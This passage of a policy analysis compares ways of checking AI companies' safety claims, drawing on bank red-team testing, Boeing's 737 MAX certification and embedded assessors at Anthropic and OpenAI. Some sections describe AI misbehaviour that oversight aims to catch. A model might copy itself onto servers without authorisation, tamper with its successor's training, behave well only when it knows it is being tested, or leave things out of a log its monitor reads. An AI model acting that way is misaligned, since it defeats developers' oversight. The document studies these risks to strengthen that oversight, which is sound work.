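- Testers may use any part of the bank's network as a route to their target, so a weak system outside the scope can still appear in the findings if it leads to an important one.
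- The authority's attestation lists the functions that were in scope but that nobody tested. A reader of the attestation can therefore see this scope limitation.
- The test manager can refuse to recognise a test that the bank has not conducted "in the right spirit".

These safeguards are good, but the authority still starts from the bank's own list of critical functions. Outsiders can't easily check how well this works because the test reports are confidential.

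The Defense Department's reports show that tests do leave out important things, though for more ordinary reasons than hiding a weakness. Most exercises and tests did not allow red teams to cause major disruption, so nobody could learn whether the forces would recover from it. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* says that the office had complained about this for more than a decade. The systems that control nuclear weapons were hard to test because their operators could not support a test and normal operations at the same time. The office was paying for a realistic virtual copy of some of them, which red teams could attack safely. AI companies could similarly let red teams attack a copy of a training or monitoring system, provided someone other than its builders checks that the copy is faithful.

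TIBER-EU strongly prefers outside testers. A bank that wants to use its own staff needs the authority's approval, and those staff are not allowed to help the defenders respond to incidents. DORA requires outside testers for at least every third test, and for every test at the largest banks. The ECB warns that internal testers already know what the bank can detect, which makes the test less like a real attack. As a compromise, it suggests bringing in an experienced outsider to manage them.

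### Too little time

A fixed end date helps the defenders. The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may prepare for months and can ignore the law. A red team's failure within 12 weeks therefore does not show that a more patient attacker would fail. Leg-ups partly correct for this by letting testers skip a stage they might have completed with more time.

Twelve weeks is generous compared with US military exercises and tests, which often last one or two weeks. In an earlier report, DOT&E said that red teams had too little time to prepare the range of attacks that the enemy they were imitating would use. The office has since expanded its long-running red teams, which in 2019 found critical weaknesses that earlier work had missed.

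Testers need skill as well as time, because a go-between can secure full access and still learn little if the testers are not good enough. In 2019 the office monitored more than 60 tests across 36 weapons and equipment programmes, and most of the tests used much weaker attacks than an advanced enemy would. DOT&E warned that such tests could leave commanders with "a false sense of confidence". None of the department's red teams could routinely match the most capable foreign governments, and by 2023 the teams were still short of staff and had lost many of their most experienced members.

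A full TIBER-EU test is also slow. The ECB's planning figures add up to 60 to 63 weeks from the start of preparation to the end of the follow-up, and the control team lead alone can expect to spend roughly 410 to 950 hours on it. At the recent pace of releases, about four major AI models would appear over those weeks. An AI company could use the full procedure to test controls that outlast any one model, such as the protection of its model weights, but it would need a much shorter version to test a model before release.

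### Whether anyone repairs the faults

A tested bank must produce a repair plan within eight weeks of hearing that the authority has accepted the testers' and defenders' reports. The European Commission requires the plan, which goes to the bank's supervisor, to list each fault's cause, the proposed repair, the staff responsible and the risk of doing nothing. But the attestation confirms that the test was done properly, not that the bank has fixed anything. TIBER-EU says only that the supervisor "might follow up", so a fault could in principle remain until the next test three years later.

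The US office goes further by having its teams explain how they exploited each weakness, offer help with repairs and return to check that the same attack no longer works. It reported in 2023 that commands "almost always" did better when its teams came back. This is encouraging, but the office was judging its own programme, and the supporting figures are in classified reports.

It also described a clear failure. To keep to a schedule, the department had installed a set of network defences, the Joint Regional Security Stacks, on its unclassified network, even though several assessments had already indicated that they did not help against realistic attacks. The red teams had access and reported what they found, but the people responsible for the schedule went ahead. OpenAI's testers had a similar experience with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A control team would not have helped them, because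 it can arrange a test but has no power over the decision that follows.

### What a safety evaluation would need

A bank can choose not to tell its defenders about a test because their explanations can wait until the test is over. But in the imaginary model review, the engineers' explanation was part of the evidence, because reaching a flag would not have explained the model's low score on the hacking tasks.

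A go-between could still collect the rest of the evidence before the training team knew about the review, by asking the people who run the servers for a copy of the model, the complete test logs and the discarded runs. The team would then have no chance to tidy the records, and the company's routine deletion of logs would matter less. This works only if the people who run the servers do not report to the executive in charge of the launch.

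The order in which the two sides give their accounts would also have to change. In a bank test, the defenders read the testers' report before they write their own. That does little harm, because the testers know what they did and the defenders must support their account with logs. An AI training team that read the investigator's findings first could, even unintentionally, shape its explanation to fit them. It would be better to ask the engineers to write down how they trained and tested the model, and what results they expect, before they see any findings. The report could also list each explanation the investigator relied on but could not check, as a red team's report lists its leg-ups.

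The control team would need at least one person who understands the training process but has no part in the launch. Few people qualify, and an engineer from another model team or an outside specialist might be the best available. The control team would also need an equivalent of the test manager, with the power to reject a scope that leaves out the main danger. Without such a person, the same executives could choose what to test and then declare the test adequate.

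Secrecy can also do harm. Security staff expect to be tested, but engineers who discover that a colleague secretly copied their records may say less in the next interview. A company could reduce the harm by telling everyone that it runs unannounced checks, without saying when, and by limiting them to records about the model.

The red-team design is best suited to testing whether people or systems react properly without warning. For instance, a company might want to know whether its monitoring would catch a misbehaving AI agent, and outside assessors have also begun to test this. The staff who run the monitoring don't need to explain anything until the exercise is over, and telling them beforehand would spoil the result.

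## The case for working inside the reviewed team

Surprise tests can't settle questions that need the engineers' explanations. To answer those, an investigator can work beside the engineers from the start, attending their meetings, reading their plans and suggesting changes before anything is built. The investigator gives up secrecy and some independence but gains knowledge that a charter, a law or a control team can't provide.

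Much of that knowledge is unwritten. In the imaginary model review, someone who sat in on the training team's weekly meetings might have heard an engineer complain that a new data filter was removing too much code, which could explain the low hacking score. Nobody would have written the remark down, so a request for all the team's documents would not have produced it.

People also have more to gain from admitting a problem to a colleague than to an inspector. If an engineer tells an inspector that a test was rushed, the whole team receives a finding against it. A colleague can help rerun the test, so telling one will probably lead to a better test.

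The main advantage of working inside the team may be timing. Suppose a team designing a monitor for an AI agent plans to let the agent write the log that the monitor reads. A reviewer working inside the team can point out that the agent could leave things out, and the team can change the design that afternoon. A reviewer who arrives three weeks before launch can only record the flaw, and executives then have to choose between a delay and a known weakness. Some tests also depend on cooperation. Gomez and colleagues note that audits of the model itself can require tight integration with the training pipeline, which investigators could hardly achieve against the training team's wishes.

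A reviewer who tells management something they heard in confidence may not be told the next thing. A reviewer who helped design the monitor would be judging their own work, so someone else needs to examine the result.

### A separate critique of the company's own report

A second examiner can also be an insider. Anthropic released an internal review of its 2025 sabotage risk report alongside METR's outside review. Internal critics use the same systems as the people who wrote the report, so they are well placed to notice what it leaves out, but they also share an employer with those people. Publishing the critique helps with this because outsiders can judge whether the objections are serious.

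A later outside review illustrates the kind of fault an internal critic could catch. METR examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether its models could automate research and development, which drew on a survey about how people inside the company used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions poorly framed, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative response. It judged the report's evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

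The survey was meant to collect the unwritten knowledge that makes cooperation attractive. Colleagues' impressions still have to be gathered carefully, and a critic with the raw answers could have caught the miscount before publication.

### How Boeing employees certified Boeing aircraft

The best-documented test of inside review comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before the aircraft can carry passengers. For more than 50 years it has delegated some of the checking to qualified people in the industry, because its own staff is small and manufacturers' engineers know the products best.

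The fullest account of how this worked on Boeing's 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers, some of whom worked for manufacturers, and gave each a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which lets a whole company act on the agency's behalf. Boeing then appointed, paid and supervised its own designees, about 1,500 employees who checked compliance for the FAA. The head of Boeing's ODA unit was also vice president for safety, security and compliance at the company's commercial aircraft division.

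Managers and advisers at Boeing stood between the designees and the FAA's engineers. The FAA wanted this arrangement partly because designees had been sending its experts so many questions. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or one engineer for about every 60 designees.

The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included safety documents on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. MCAS acted on faulty sensor data before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

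### What Boeing's survey found

In November 2016, at the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed its designees about "undue pressure". More than 520 took part, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee.

Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, which is roughly 200 people if everyone who took part answered the question. Of that group, 80% had experienced it more than once. In addition, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In their comments, designees blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both the FAA's representative and Boeing's technical expert.

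Only about a third of the designees took part, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. But even if nobody else felt any pressure, 200 people would be about 13% of the unit. "Potential" pressure is also a broad term, and the survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That is a good result for training, but an employee can know where to send a complaint and still be afraid to. The former general manager and the former chief engineer of the 737 MAX programme both knew about the survey, and neither regarded undue pressure as a significant problem.

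### What stayed inside Boeing

The committee found several occasions on which designees knew something important and the FAA did not hear it from them.

| When | What designees knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, fearing that a "new function" would mean more certification and training | A designee approved the plan |
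| 2015–2018 | A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to react to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" | Several designees knew, but no rule required them to tell the FAA |
| 2016 | MCAS activated repeatedly on a test flight, and the pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft | A designee questioned it; Boeing found no breach of its requirements and made minor adjustments |
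| 2017 | A cockpit alert about disagreeing sensors did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft | Boeing kept delivering the aircraft without telling customers or the FAA |

Boeing disputes the first of these. Its lawyer wrote that the team had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee's staff replied that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use only.

In another case, a designee asked how faulty sensor data would affect MCAS, a problem close to what went wrong in the crashes, and colleagues largely dismissed the question. Consistent with the argument for cooperation, people inside the company had noticed the danger early, but their colleagues explained it away and nobody outside had a chance to disagree.

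The committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that Boeing's designees "were impaired from acting independently of the company". The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA had commissioned, also found signs of undue pressure and said Boeing's internal procedures had prevented designees from raising concerns freely with the FAA. The committee's staff thought that FAA specialists who fully understood MCAS would probably have realised it could overpower the other flight controls.

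That last claim is plausible but hard to test, because the FAA's senior managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts, including on a rudder cable in the 737 MAX. In a survey of FAA safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure seemed to interfere with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff surveyed replied, but the result suggests that moving reviewers onto a regulator's payroll does not free them from the company's influence.

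Delegation also has a long record of apparent success. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work. The committee investigated only Boeing's unit, where the company chose the reviewers, decided their pay and controlled their contact with the regulator. Its findings are strong evidence about that arrangement but provide little evidence about other manufacturers.

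### The reforms and their results

Regulators had tried to fix the problem before the crashes. A settlement that took effect in January 2016 barred the two most senior people in Boeing's unit from advocating for the company. The survey later that year suggests the settlement did not affect the designees' daily work. The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020).

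Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two cases. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that one concerned the structure of the unit and interference with its members, and the other pressure over an aircraft inspection. The committee had put Boeing's gross profit for 2018 at nearly $20 billion, so a fine of this size could do little more than embarrass the company.

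The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 allows larger penalties for manufacturers that put undue pressure on designees, and gives the FAA more authority over designees. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, it also extended federal whistleblower protection to the employees, contractors and suppliers of aircraft manufacturers. An engineer at a parts supplier can now report a fault with the protection that airline employees already had.

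Early in 2021, government auditors found that the ODA programme still did not prevent designees from having conflicting duties, and that stopping interference with designees "remains a concern" (AIN, 2021). These findings came too soon to judge the new law.

Better evidence came from an expert panel required by law. Its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. By then Boeing had changed who managed its designees. The Air Current reports that the panel credited the company with reducing opportunities for interference. But some designees doubted that Boeing's systems for reporting safety concerns would protect them from retaliation. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) reproduces the panel's explanation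 that retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings. Senator Maria Cantwell said at a hearing in April 2024, according to her office, that interference was still occurring.

According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including the 44 directed at Boeing.

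In October 2024 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the FAA was still struggling to handle allegations of undue pressure at Boeing. Gilbert (2024) reports in *DOT IG* that changes to the FAA's review process had delayed its decisions on such allegations, and that FAA managers had begun a request to expand Boeing's delegated powers without knowing that investigations into undue pressure were still open.

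The reforms therefore seem to have made interference harder but left retaliation possible, and complaints that reached the regulator could still be delayed there. Repeating the 2016 survey with the same questions would test more directly whether designees feel safer.

### Whether safety staff should leave

Some critics think that no amount of protection would make safety work inside the leading AI companies worthwhile. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, made this case in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (8 October 2026). He accepts that staff have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that their work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal for safety work, making the next model easier to ship.

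According to this objection, one of cooperation's main benefits can also do harm. A reviewer who fixes a fault at the design stage helps the company launch on time. Everyone gains from that if the launch is safe, but if the whole programme is too dangerous, as Bengio believes, removing its visible faults one by one may only help it continue.

Bengio also describes how he once played down warnings about his own research because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. Safety staff with large salaries and shares could easily do the same. But Bengio has an interest too, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and his letter invites readers to join efforts like it.

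People who stay often say that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) reports hearing this from safety researchers he knows, who feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the same attitude less flatteringly. In an interview that Bengio quotes, he spoke of "almost resignation" among colleagues who put their heads down and tried to make their own work as safe as they could.

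The strength of the argument about replacements depends on how much influence the person making it has. It gives reviewers a reason to stay if they have stopped a bad test from counting or got a safeguard redesigned, but not if their objections change nothing. Staff could test their own case by writing down each year which decisions they changed.

Researchers who stay at an AI company can still speak publicly about the risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when Coxon resigned, key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had been Benton's manager and puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Their openness is encouraging, but criticising an industry is easier than writing a critical finding about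 a colleague's model.

Others have joined knowing the risks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had studied catastrophic risks from AI for years before he went to Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He explained his reasons in a post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He showed it to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, but said he spoke only for himself.

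Benton took a middle course by leaving Anthropic for METR. He is pessimistic about restraining AI development while "the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies", and wants to show that independent checks are possible. Someone who makes this move brings recent knowledge of how a company works, but that knowledge becomes more outdated with each new model. Outside assessors will still need somebody inside to explain things, as METR needed Korbak at OpenAI before the company dismissed him. Such people would be harder to find if every safety-minded employee followed Bengio's advice.

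### Protections for an inside reviewer

Boeing's experience suggests that someone with no part in the launch should decide the pay, performance rating and any layoff of a reviewer inside an AI team. A separate manager is not enough if the training team's opinion still decides the reviewer's bonus. The reviewer can then work alongside the engineers every day without depending on them for a career.

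The reviewer should also be required to report certain things outside the team. At Boeing, designees could stay silent about a "catastrophic" simulator result without breaking any rule. An AI company could list the events that reviewers must always report to internal audit or a named director, such as a failed test for a dangerous ability, a disabled safeguard or a cancelled evaluation. These reports should bypass the team's managers, and the company should protect anyone who makes one from retaliation.

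Mandatory reporting could make engineers less candid, which would defeat the purpose of working beside them. A short list of what must be reported, which everyone has read in advance, limits this problem. Engineers can then speak freely about most of their work, and they are less likely to feel betrayed when the reviewer reports something on the list.

A right to record dissent would deal with concerns that colleagues explain away. The reviewer would write down the objection and the team its answer, and both would go to the people deciding on the launch. The team may well be right, and the reviewer may agree after hearing the answer, but a third person could then judge whether "no requirement violated" answers a question about whether the system is safe.

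The company should also separate advice from approval. One reviewer could work with the team throughout the design, while another who had no part in it examines the finished system. A small company could have reviewers from two model teams swap places for the final check.

Finally, whoever receives these reports needs time to read them. The FAA had 24 engineers for about 1,500 designees, so even frank designees could have overwhelmed it with reports. An AI company that places a reviewer in every team but has one busy director read all their objections would have the same problem.

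## The case for outside assessors with inside access

A reviewer who works inside a team learns what the engineers know, but the company still pays their salary. An embedded assessor can work in the same office and attend the same meetings while an outside body sets their pay and decides their promotion. In the strictest version of this arrangement, the company pays the outside body nothing, and the assessors see whatever the company's own risk staff see. Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting outside assessors in autumn 2026, on very different terms.

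In the imaginary model review, an assessor with this kind of access could search the test records and find the discarded runs without asking the training team. A delayed launch would not affect the assessor's bonus or the value of their shares. If the company refused to show them something, they could say so publicly, which an employee usually can't do without risking their job.

Inside access also lets assessors review material that a company cannot publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company has to keep some information relevant to its safety work private because it would help attackers or competitors. An assessor can read that information and publish a reasoned conclusion about it, so the public still has to trust someone but does not have to rely on the company alone.

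### What tests of a finished model miss

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late.

Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the public can use it. A model pursuing aims its developers did not intend might set up unauthorised copies of itself on the company's servers or tamper with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, including whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs and how staff respond to warnings. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, so they may behave well in a test but not in ordinary work.

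Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face by experimental models. Embedded assessors might have missed the problem too, but they would at least have been on site at the time.

In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the organisation lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control over it or its successors:

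- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests and red-teaming suggest the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while staff were using it inside the company.
- If the model did plan subversion, somebody would notice from its reasoning.

An outsider with a copy of the finished model can test the claim about tendencies. They would also need the training records to check what training rewarded, and the logs of the model's use to check what it did inside the company. Apollo wants to do this work and has an interest in persuading companies to allow it, but any assessor would need the same evidence to check each claim.

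### How METR's access grew

Outside assessors used to have much less access, as METR's work with Anthropic shows. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. METR even had to ask the company whether any employee had raised a whistleblower complaint about the report.

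The review was still useful. An earlier draft of it listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9, mostly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low and judged that Anthropic's redactions were small and justified.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

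By the autumn METR was carrying out what it called a "high-access" assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the findings, which METR published on 5 November, raised concern about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and prompted calls for regulation. An outside assessor had given the public important information that testing a released model could not have revealed.

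Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

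Readers could follow nearly all of METR's argument in 2025, when it had seen less. A year later METR knew far more, but readers had to take more of its judgement on trust. The assessor's independence therefore matters more, because few outsiders can check the reasoning.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Those other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

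*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the announcement, describes the terms. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

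These terms do not quite match METR's November assessment, for which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR may have done that work under separate terms. Anyone relying on an assessment needs to know which terms applied, because a right to remove customer data is much narrower than a right to remove anything non-public.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. Apollo Research is looking for subversion. METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a later test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is checking whether OpenAI's own evaluations detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping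 to monitor and debug training.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people from METR | Six from Apollo, plus staff from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Duration | Continuing access, under Anthropic's September pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce, two planned assessments for METR |
| Systems | Internal tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, checkpoints, records and tests, which differ by assessor |
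| Further requests | Staff may share information with METR as they would with colleagues | OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
| Payment | None, though METR uses AI models free of charge | None to METR or Transluce; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, devices and workspace |
| Staff vetting | Evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
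| Redaction | Narrow categories agreed beforehand, with no veto | Confidential or non-public information, but in Apollo's case not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Attestation | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent evidence, to publish what staff tell it |
| Unreleased models | METR publishes its own assessments, subject to redaction | Transluce may study an internal-only model but not publish results about it |
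| Appeals | METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified | Transluce can go to executives and then to a board-level safety committee |

Anthropic's agreement is much closer to the strict version. At OpenAI the assessors have to specify in advance much of what they need, so they are less likely to come across a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

Goodfire has a different role again, providing technical help to the reviewed team. Its work may well make models safer, but it should not count as an independent check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings, and comments that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned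 it down.

OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce said in its announcement that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx objects that employees "help you find your blind spots", and an approved list is likely to leave out some employees who know about them.

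OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of the September promise. That seems fair. A six-week pilot with a well-chosen assessor can produce real findings, but OpenAI should not say that it gives the assessor the same access as an employee.

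METR staff have also spent short periods inside both companies attacking the systems that monitor AI agents, and found new weaknesses each time.

### The right to publish a refusal

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce can ask for more access as its work proceeds and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This term could help investigators of every kind.

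A reviewed team faces few consequences for slow or partial answers when only the investigator knows about them. Under Transluce's terms, a manager who refuses to hand over test transcripts has to expect the refusal to appear in a public report. The manager can still refuse, and may have a good reason, but has to be ready to defend the decision. Internal auditors can report a refusal to the board and inspectors general can report one to Congress, while an outside assessor working under such terms can report it to the public.

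A useful report on an assessor's access would give the date of each request and each answer, and describe any refusals. Suppose an assessor makes 20 requests, and the company grants 14 the next day, grants 4 after three weeks and refuses 2. The company could truthfully announce that it had approved 90% of requests, even if the four late answers arrived too late to use. Even a detailed report would not cover documents that the assessor didn't know to ask for.

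Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo plans two public reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. METR may likewise disclose whether Anthropic used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

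Attestation is a harder case. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team over lunch that colleagues skipped a test. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule helps prevent assessors from publishing gossip or mistaken recollections. But to seek confirmation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. If only a few people could have known about the skipped test, OpenAI may be able to guess who talked, and after the October dismissals some staff will be cautious about taking that risk. Assessors could reduce it by looking for a written record first and asking for attestation only when they find none.

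Reports on refusals are easier to use if every assessor writes them in the same form. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations in areas such as access, independence and transparency. If Apollo, METR and Transluce all reported against it, a reader could compare their conditions at different companies and see whether access improved from year to year. Because the standard is a minimum, however, an assessor could meet it and still have seen too little to answer the question the public cares about.

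OpenAI's restriction on internal-only models is probably the most serious limit in Transluce's terms. Apollo's argument for inside access is largely about models the public has never seen, but Transluce can publish results only on released ones. If it finds something alarming in an unreleased model, the public won't be told. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

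OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), which describes the principles for outside assessors that the company published in September. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify for a finding that a company ignored its own rules, since no attacker could exploit that. A fixed number of days for each kind of finding would prevent arguments later.

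### The dispute over Apollo's assessment

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the programme, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training".

OpenAI had said in November that Apollo would receive selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, and could talk to researchers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions continued. Faisal (2026) quotes both men in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* and reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer,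 told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

The two accounts may reflect a misunderstanding. OpenAI had promised "selected" material for a first stage, and Chen spoke of "initial" access, so the company may have intended to start small and add more. Meinke was describing the full scope as OpenAI now interpreted it. The written agreement and the messages about scope would show which reading is better, but neither side had published them by 5 December.

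Apollo has the stronger argument on the substance. It set out to examine training, evaluations, internal use and the detectability of a model's reasoning. Records from one part of one model's training could help it examine training, but could not show whether a model had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using it. Nightingale reached a similar conclusion, writing in a memo that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Nightingale was not a neutral observer, as it had already criticised the programme in November.

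EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had said earlier that even the original terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted those terms as a compromise, then had to argue over them. Three weeks of negotiation would also use up more than a sixth of the four-month assessment unless OpenAI extended it.

The dispute shows why an assessor's right to talk about its conditions matters. Without Meinke's statement, readers of Apollo's final report might not have learned about the narrower scope until the spring. But Chen's reply also shows the risk of speaking out, since Apollo still needed OpenAI to decide in its favour and had just annoyed the people making the decision. A right to appeal to someone who does not run the research, with a deadline for an answer, would have given Apollo an alternative to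 complaining on social media.

### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and cited a precedent in banking, where regulators place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic repeated the comparison in October. The working arrangements are alike. Resident examiners have desks at the largest banks, attend meetings and learn over months how the business runs.

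Title 12 of the US Code lets national bank examiners investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank does not choose its examiners and cannot dismiss them. Regulators can order it to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives, and obstructing an examination is a federal crime. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. METR has none of these powers at Anthropic. If it finds a dangerous practice, it can tell the company and then the public.

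METR's one advantage over bank examiners is that it can publish its findings. Examiners' reports are confidential, and the public usually learns of a problem only if the regulator takes formal action or the bank fails. A company about to sell shares may fear a critical public report more than a private warning. But the threat of publication works only as long as the company cares about its reputation and lets the assessor stay.

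Legal power has not protected bank examiners from the banks' influence. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest US banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to work out why its supervisors had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described staff who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. One person told him they had seen "capture", where supervisors come to see things as the supervised firm does, set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended a culture in which staff could disagree openly.

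Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and was assigned to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Bernstein (2014) reports in ProPublica's *Inside the New York Fed* that her superiors pressed her to change the finding, she refused, and the Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In one discussion of a Goldman deal, a colleague worried that too much criticism would discourage the bank from disclosing such things in future.

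The colleague wanted to keep the bank's goodwill even though Goldman was legally obliged to answer the examiners' questions. He may have been right that a friendly bank volunteers more information. Any assessor who works on site and hopes staff will keep speaking frankly could have the same worry.

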